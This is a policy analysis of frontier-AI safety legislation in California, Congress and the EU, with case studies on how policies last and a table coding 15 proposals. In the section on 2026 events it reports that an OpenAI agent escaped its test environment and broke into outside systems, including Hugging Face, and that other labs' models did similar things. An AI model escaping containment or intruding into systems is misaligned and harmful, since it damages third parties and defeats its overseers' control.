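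California legislators introduced several AI bills on December 7, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, examines them in *RTFB* (2026). AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, has the Assembly speaker as a co-author, and Mowshowitz thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes much further than SB 1047 did. It would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, require a minimum level of spending on safety, and delay the use of new models to develop their successors. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

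These proposals fit the view of SB 53 as a foundation, since AB 1 can strengthen an existing law instead of starting again. But the hacks may explain much of the new interest more simply. They were focusing events, and Newsom issued his order amid alarm about them. California might have returned to stricter rules even if he had vetoed SB 53 too.

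## Federal proposals on frontier AI

Congress has never required developers of frontier models to guard against catastrophes, but its proposals for doing so changed quickly in 2026. In June the leading proposal would have suspended many state AI laws for three years. By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Unlike the California and New York laws, all three would let the government block a dangerous model.

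### Early proposals

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for regulating AI. It called for an independent body to license companies that build advanced models, but it set no budget or deadline.

Another group of senators introduced a much more detailed bill, S. 5616, in December 2024. The bill, published by GovInfo, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power. It expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

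Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Energy Department would have tested advanced systems, and developers that released a system without taking part in the testing would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the department would also have used the results to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements. Congress passed none of these proposals.

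### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. The draft had two more backers from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

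The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, presented these duties as a way to extend the leading state laws nationwide. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, a firm legal basis and authorized $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

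But the draft covered much more than safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it included a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose AI-related mass layoffs. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The sponsors responded by cutting the draft down to the part on frontier models, which they introduced on July 23 as a separate 74-page bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

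### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below. The table is based on the bill, and its revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
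| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing review |

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, and the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. The verifier's role addresses a weakness of SB 53, which lets a company loosen its plan and still comply. A company that breaks the proposed rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasts. A month-long violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

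Because of the revenue test, a new laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and not need a safety plan. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The standard for a good enough plan is also loose. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $10 billion. A verifier who expected $50 billion in benefits could approve the model, unless the regulator's rules prevented it.

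The July bill is stricter than California's SB 53 about reporting incidents. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. SB 53 generally requires a report only when the loss of control causes death or injury, so the July bill would probably have covered some of the hacks that SB 53 missed.

### The power to stop a model

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

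The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company if there was no time. That order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke an order willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

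This power covers only emergencies. If a model seemed likely to become dangerous in a year, the secretary might have no grounds to act. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Companies would gain some protection from improvised White House restrictions, but the government would lose flexibility in a crisis the drafters had not foreseen.

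### A regulator created in one line

The bill gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates this post. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety plans and verifiers, but the bill drops the funding authorization and special hiring powers that the June draft gave the office.

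Developers would pay their own auditors. Large developers would also pay fees, but these would cover only the cost of registering them. The office would have legal power and would probably be blamed for a disaster, so it would pass two of the four tests of a responsible agency. Without money for staff, it could become another unfunded mandate.

Licensed verifiers might take over some of the work, but they would need time to set up. The largest developers would have a year to hire one after the first license was issued. If the rules took the full 180 days, that deadline would fall at least 18 months after the bill became law.

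OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework has a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's main requirements, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that don't yet exist. The verifiers' work under the FRONTIER Act likely relies on methods that don't yet exist too.

The verifiers would gain paying customers and broad immunity from lawsuits, so they have a concentrated interest in its passage. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill at once.

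### A Senate draft and a proposed ban

In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill they might introduce within days, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The draft would have imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The September draft offered both sides more than the June draft, but it isn't among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues discussed in December.

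Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that month. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems that show warning signs listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would stop part of AI companies' business, whereas other bills would make them pay for audits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for strict regulation but opposes a general pause.

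### The December bills

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Hashim and colleagues describe the three newer texts, which the table compares with the July bill.

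| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Under secretary in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI |
| Who examines the models or safety plans | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
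| When the government can block a model | In an emergency | If the model is dangerous | Before release, by refusing approval | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous, even before internal use |
| Binding federal safety standards | Minimum rules for safety plans | No | Approval needed for release | Yes |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overrides them | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |
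| Sponsors | Both parties | Democrat | Democrat | Both parties |

SAFE is the strictest of the three newer texts. It would make developers liable when a model harms outsiders through actions nobody intended. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into building them, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their own successors.

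The bills would also divide the costs differently. Under the July FRONTIER Act, companies would pay the auditors and verifiers directly. SAFE's government evaluators would need either appropriations or fees from developers, so SAFE is more exposed to the budget problems that held up asteroid detection. But government evaluators don't depend on business from the companies they examine.

The SAFE draft would also be slow to take effect. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment.

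### Preemption as a bargaining price

Preemption of state laws has been the main thing supporters of federal rules could offer the industry. It gives companies one set of rules instead of many, and some protection against stricter state laws later. Supporters get national coverage and a federal regulator, but they can no longer turn to the states if the federal law turns out to be weak.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters defended the July bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork." But existing state laws differ fairly little, because New York copied most of California's law. For now, companies may benefit more from protection against future state laws, such as the limits on AI research that a California senator proposed in December.

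The first attempts to override state laws offered almost nothing in exchange. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, with no federal safety standard to replace them. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to get similar language into the annual defense act. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the act passed that month with other AI provisions, on military and intelligence uses. Attaching a little-known measure to a must-pass bill can help it become law, but the tactic doesn't help much when a measure has this many opponents.

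President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws that month, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws anyway, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier bill with mandatory outside audits shortly before the June draft came out, and IAPP's *A view from DC* says the timing was probably not a coincidence.

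The June draft offered substantive provisions on catastrophic risk in exchange for preempting state laws, but safety groups thought the trade was not worth it. Carson, a critic quoted in a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its preemption clause.

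The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue companies under the federal act. But the override had no end date, while the June draft's would have lasted three years.

The bill could also have left a gap in protection, because it sets no delay for overriding state laws but gives large developers a year to publish their federal safety plans. The override clause refers to "new substantive obligations", which could be read as sparing existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill as the clause's targets. If courts agreed with the summary, developers might have spent months with no state or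 federal rules on safety plans.

The newest bills avoid these disputes by leaving stronger state laws in force. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards. The sponsors probably also see less need to make concessions to win industry support now that company leaders are asking for regulation and Democrats are about to control Congress. But companies would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones, so they have more reason to fight the details.

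### What changed in 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock reports that Trump administration officials, who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, then began to take them seriously. On June 2 the president signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Even then, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements.

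In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

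The hacks meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The harm came from testing rather than from a product on sale, so a law that covers only public releases would not have covered it. SAFE is particularly well suited to such cases because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally. Beyer and Jacobs both cited recent incidents when they released its outline in November.

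The hacks can't fully explain the proposals, because the June draft came before the hacks and the sponsors were probably already working on the July bill. The hacks fit the earlier pattern in which an event speeds up a measure already under way.

The industry's public position also changed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The office of Rep. Whitesides said a bill to monitor AI systems that help build their successors was a direct response to their statement. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

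In November, Amodei set out more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. SAFE closely resembles this plan. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

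His suspicion has some basis, since a leading company could gain if its rivals had to slow down. But evaluators and blocking powers would also bind Anthropic. A better test is whether the companies spend money and lobbying effort on a particular bill, which would make them sponsors rather than supporters. So far companies have found it easier to praise narrower measures. Google, for example, endorsed a bill that would let developers share information about threats without breaking antitrust law, according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026).

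The White House has gone further than its June order. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The executive branch is therefore already imposing some of the oversight that Congress is still debating. Because no statute backs these demands, a later president could drop them much more easily.

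Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI did not seem to decide many races, but that campaign groups favoring safety rules did well and those backed by the AI industry did poorly. Members of Congress may now be less afraid of the industry's campaign money.

### Will Congress pass a law?

There is a good case that Congress will act. Members have detailed texts ready, and the hacks showed a clear danger. Company leaders say they want rules, and Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Democrats will control the committees and the floor schedule from January. The White House already makes demands similar to MONITOR's, so the president might accept a law that confirms them.

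The record so far suggests caution about these bills' chances of passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). FRONTIER and MONITOR will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again. SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the other two newer bills have none. The president could veto any of these bills, and he may prefer the powers he uses now to a law that limits them.

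The White House's actions could also make a law seem less urgent, as voluntary screening may have done for synthetic DNA. Three competing bills could cause further delay if each sponsor holds out for a different version. Leaving state laws alone may also lose some Republican votes and industry support.

Congress now seems more likely than not to pass a law on frontier AI in the next two years, but probably not one as strict as the SAFE draft. The easiest provisions to pass would be incident reports, outside audits and a limited emergency power, since members of both parties sponsored all three in the July bill. Congress could also take up a narrower measure such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it in July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS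 LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

The annual defense act is the obvious bill to attach any of these proposals to, and Congress usually finishes it in December. If SAFE's main provisions became law that way in December 2027, most would take effect in mid-2029, under a new president.

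## What happens after adoption

A new president can enforce an inherited AI law, neglect it or ask Congress to change it, so passing the law doesn't determine how long it will work. A policy is durable if it keeps working for years, through changes of government, tight budgets and fading public interest. Durability is the last of the five stages of adoption, and a proposal can still fail here after getting through the other four.

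After a law passes, the program it creates still needs enough support every year to continue. If a program has a 90 percent chance of surviving each annual budget, it has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten in a row. Ending a preventive measure early also limits how much risk it can remove. Halving a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster for 15 months lowers the chance of a disaster in that time by about 0.6 percentage points. Halving it for 20 years lowers the chance over those 20 years by almost 9 points.

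### Why some reforms last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik examined six reforms in his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), he chose reforms that were meant to help the general public, had no powerful groups behind them, and often went against politicians' own interests. Most plans for preventing catastrophes also fit that description. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the political battle doesn't end when a law passes.

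He found that reforms last longest when they change institutions or the way the government makes policy. They are also safer once people have benefits to lose or have invested money expecting the reform to stay. Airline deregulation had several of these advantages. Congress voted in 1978 to end federal control of fares and routes, and later closed the agency that had set them. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new low-cost carriers entered the market, so reversing the reform would have meant recreating an agency and disrupting a changed industry. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but left the same committees free to write new ones, and Congress soon began adding them.

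Medicare shows how beneficiaries can protect a program. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older people would mobilize to defend their new health benefits. The program has been a great political success. Some of its sponsors had hoped it would also lead to similar coverage for other groups, but it did not.

Prevention rarely creates defenders like these, apart from people with jobs or contracts at stake, such as the companies that sell to Project BioShield. The researcher Stuart Kasdin found that programs survive better when the government funds them through the tax code or as entitlements, which pay everyone who qualifies. Most prevention programs depend on yearly appropriations from Congress instead, which puts them at a further disadvantage.

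### Reversal: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered many subjects, including worker protections and studies of AI's risks, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. It was one of 78 orders and memorandums he rescinded that day, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*.

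Revoking an executive order doesn't automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed another that told his advisers to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that might conflict with his new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Some parts of Biden's order ended and others survived in a different form.

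| Part of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on their most powerful models | Ended. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in 2024 but never finished it. |
| Instructions on protecting workers | Ended with the order |
| Testing and guidelines, mostly the work of the AI Safety Institute | Continued under a new name |
| Screening of DNA orders from federally funded researchers | The White House replaced the framework in November 2026 |
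| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | The White House replaced them in April 2025 but kept each agency's chief AI officer |

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body to which the SAFE AI draft would give new powers. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

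An office can outlast the order behind it without continuing to do the same job. The center is still active. That month the company Scale AI published a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the center's independence is in doubt. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

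A statute would make the center harder to abolish. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Federal oversight of new models has also partly returned, through the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House finished a framework for the testing in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell how closely the framework resembled the old reporting requirement.

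Patashnik's account fits these results fairly well. The reporting duty was new and few people had come to depend on it, while the institute had staff and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the new administration's preferences explain them about as well, since the administration dropped a duty that companies disliked and kept work it found useful.

### Lapse: the pandemic preparedness act

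Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006. The act supports the national medical stockpile and grants to hospitals and health departments. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps companies develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies.

Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019, each time changing it in response to recent outbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). After the H1N1 flu pandemic, which mainly affected children, the 2013 version added measures for treating children in emergencies. After Ebola and Zika, the 2019 version renewed several infectious disease programs.

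Many of the 2019 provisions expired at the end of September 2023, although Congress never voted to end them. Committees in both chambers had approved renewal bills that summer and fall, but they disagreed about what the act should cover. The Senate bill had a section on drug shortages, while the Republican leaders of the House committee thought shortage measures for the Food and Drug Administration belonged elsewhere. Axios (2024) reported that repeated government funding deadlines also made a deal harder.

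Little stopped when the provisions expired, because most of them only authorized spending and Congress kept funding several of the programs, including the main grants for hospitals and for state and local health departments. The interagency body that coordinates work on medical defenses still meets regularly, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026). In October 2026 the health department was recruiting members for two advisory committees on preparedness (ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026)).

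A few powers do end on a fixed date, including one that lets certain state and local staff move temporarily to emergency work. Congress extended seven such provisions to the end of 2024, and then several of them to September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). The American Society for Microbiology reports that a presidential council on antibiotic resistance, which the 2019 act authorized, has not met since early 2025. The lapse may not be the reason, because the council last met more than a year after it. The change of administration in January 2025 is at least as likely a cause.

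The greater harm is probably policy drift, a term political scientists such as Galvin and Hacker use for a law that works less well because it stays the same while the problem changes. A separate law in December 2022 made some of the changes that would normally go into a renewal, but the act has not been revised after COVID-19 the way it was after much smaller outbreaks.

Hospitals and health departments have a strong reason to defend their grants every year, and they also want the act renewed. In November 2023, more than 100 organizations asked Congress for a five-year renewal, according to the American Hospital Association. But as long as the grants continue, hospitals and health departments lose little from each month of delay.

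On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill. Trahan's office wrote in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) that the lapse has created uncertainty for agencies and suppliers. Congress has only until early January to pass the bill, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in 2027.

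### Postponement: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws, poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

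Separate duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that analyzes job applications, school exams or loan requests (Euronews, 2025) and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed delaying these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of them would have started.

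| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful uses | February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban from December 2026 on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
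| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The amendments therefore did not change the part of the act that deals most directly with catastrophic risk. They also gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers to inspect and fine companies, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how companies could comply weren't ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The bodies missed both dates and published the first standard in October 2026. By March 2026, seven months after their own deadline, only 8 of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which office would be its contact for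 enforcement, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news article.

The duties on general-purpose models were easier to put into practice. They apply to far fewer companies, and the AI Office can enforce them without waiting for 27 governments. The Commission refers developers of these models to a code of practice and hasn't requested standards. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

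The office used the first of these powers on August 24, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

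Postponing the high-risk duties was reasonable if companies couldn't tell how to comply, but part of the effect is permanent. The act exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring program in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely without complying, which the old timetable would not have allowed. The exemption will matter less for software that changes often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were already on sale.

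A delay also rewards the companies that waited. A firm that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than it needed to, so it may wait longer before preparing for the next deadline. Firms may then never make the investments that usually help a reform last.

### How easy each kind of policy is to undo

| Kind of policy | Who can end it | What that takes | How it can weaken without a formal end |
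|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A signature | Agencies ignore it |
| Budget line | Congress | Leaving it out of one year's spending bill | A smaller sum, or inflation |
| Regulator's standard | The regulator, a court or Congress | Usually a new rule, with reasons that can stand up in court | Lax enforcement |
| Statute | The legislature, in the US usually with the president's agreement | A new law | Expiry, postponement or lack of money |

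A statute is usually the hardest of the four to repeal, but it may not last the longest. The preparedness grants, which were annual budget lines, outlived the legal provisions that authorized them because their recipients kept asking for the money. A budget line with weaker support is easier to cut. For example, the Biden administration proposed a cut to NEO Surveyor in 2022 that came with a two-year delay.

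FERC's solar-storm standards have stayed in force through three changes of president. A president can't simply revoke them, and power companies have already built the required studies into their planning. Even an executive action can be hard to reverse if the government has bought land, built something or signed long contracts as a result. Biden's AI order mostly produced reports and guidelines, which a successor could easily drop.

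### When lasting rules lock in mistakes

Durability makes a bad policy more harmful, and legislators are more likely to make mistakes about a technology that is changing quickly. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the national governments added one during the negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT was released. If they had passed the first draft quickly, the EU would have had a hard-to-change law that largely failed to cover the most powerful models.

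The act's critics think it locked in other mistakes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act's high-risk rules are too demanding and that the amendments only delayed them. If she is right, companies will face much the same problem in December 2027. Rules that are too weak can also be hard to change, because companies that have adapted to them will resist stricter ones.

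One response is a review clause, which requires officials to reexamine a law at set times while it stays in force. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned uses, and the amendments cited that requirement when they added the ban on sexual images made without consent. So the EU was able to strengthen one part of the law while delaying another. But legislators can ignore the results of a review.

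An expiry date, or sunset clause, is harder to ignore because the law ends unless legislators renew it. It also gives supporters of an update a deadline they can cite. Earlier versions of the pandemic act expired in 2011 and 2018, and each time Congress passed an improved version, though months late. But after the act expired in 2023, Congress went more than three years without fully renewing it because of a dispute about drug shortages. When Congress passes few laws, an expiry date helps those who gain from delay.

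The AI Act uses a milder version for some of its technical details. The Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless the Parliament or the national governments object at least three months before it ends. Either can also revoke it at any time. By about November 2028, the Commission must report on how it has used the power. Legislators therefore get a regular chance to stop the updates, but if they deadlock, the rule stays in force and the Commission can still correct it.

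## Which features went with adoption

Of 15 proposals in asteroid detection, grid protection, biodefense and AI, only six had gone into operation by December 2026. Whether a proposal had a responsible agency distinguishes those six from the other nine fairly well. A recent disaster makes a modest difference, and who pays and what industry wants make hardly any.

### The coding rules

Fixed rules let another reader repeat the comparison or dispute a particular entry.

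- **Who pays first:** taxpayers or companies, even if companies later pass the cost to customers.
- **Recent disaster:** yes if a harm of the kind the proposal addresses drew national attention in the three years before the main decision. This measures salience narrowly, since it ignores ordinary news coverage.
- **Responsible agency:** yes if one public body already had legal power over whoever must act, plus staff and a regular budget for that kind of work. Money for the proposal itself doesn't count, because funding is one of the stages. The rule leaves out blame, which is hard to judge before a disaster.
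- **Industry position:** opposed if the main trade groups or the largest affected companies asked officials to reject or weaken the proposal.
- **Operation:** someone is doing what the proposal called for, on roughly the scale it called for.

| Proposal | Who pays first | Recent disaster | Responsible agency | Industry position | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 asteroid goal | Taxpayers | No | Yes | None affected | In operation |
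| 2005 asteroid mandate | Taxpayers | No | Yes | None affected | Funded |
| NEO Surveyor | Taxpayers | No | Yes | Not opposed | Funded |
| Solar-storm standards | Companies | No | Yes | Opposed | In operation |
| Pulse protection | Companies | No | No | Opposed | Proposed |
| Physical-security standard | Companies | Yes | Yes | Accepted | In operation |
| Cold-weather standards | Companies | Yes | Yes | Accepted | In operation |
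| Project BioShield | Taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Supported | In operation |
| 2021 pandemic plan | Taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Not opposed | Proposed |
| DNA screening, executive policy | Companies | No | No | Supported | Binding |
| DNA screening, federal statute | Companies | No | No | Supported | Proposed |
| SB 1047 | Companies | No | No | Opposed | Proposed |
| SB 53 | Companies | No | No | Opposed, except Anthropic | In operation |
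| RAISE Act | Companies | No | No | Opposed | Binding |
| Federal AI bills | Companies | Yes | No | Divided | Proposed |

Several entries are judgment calls. NASA searches for asteroids every night, but it has found fewer than half of those covered by the 2005 mandate, which called for 90 percent, so the mandate doesn't count as operating. Protection against electromagnetic pulses is coded as having no responsible agency because the EMP Commission sent much of its advice to Homeland Security, which couldn't order power companies to act. FERC could have ordered them to, so another reader might code that case differently.

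The federal AI bills lack an agency partly because their drafters keep choosing different ones. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill named the Energy Department. Senators later considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The December bills then called for a new regulator.

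### What the counts show

| Feature | In operation when present | In operation when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers pay first | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| Recent disaster | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Responsible agency | 5 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| No industry opposition | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

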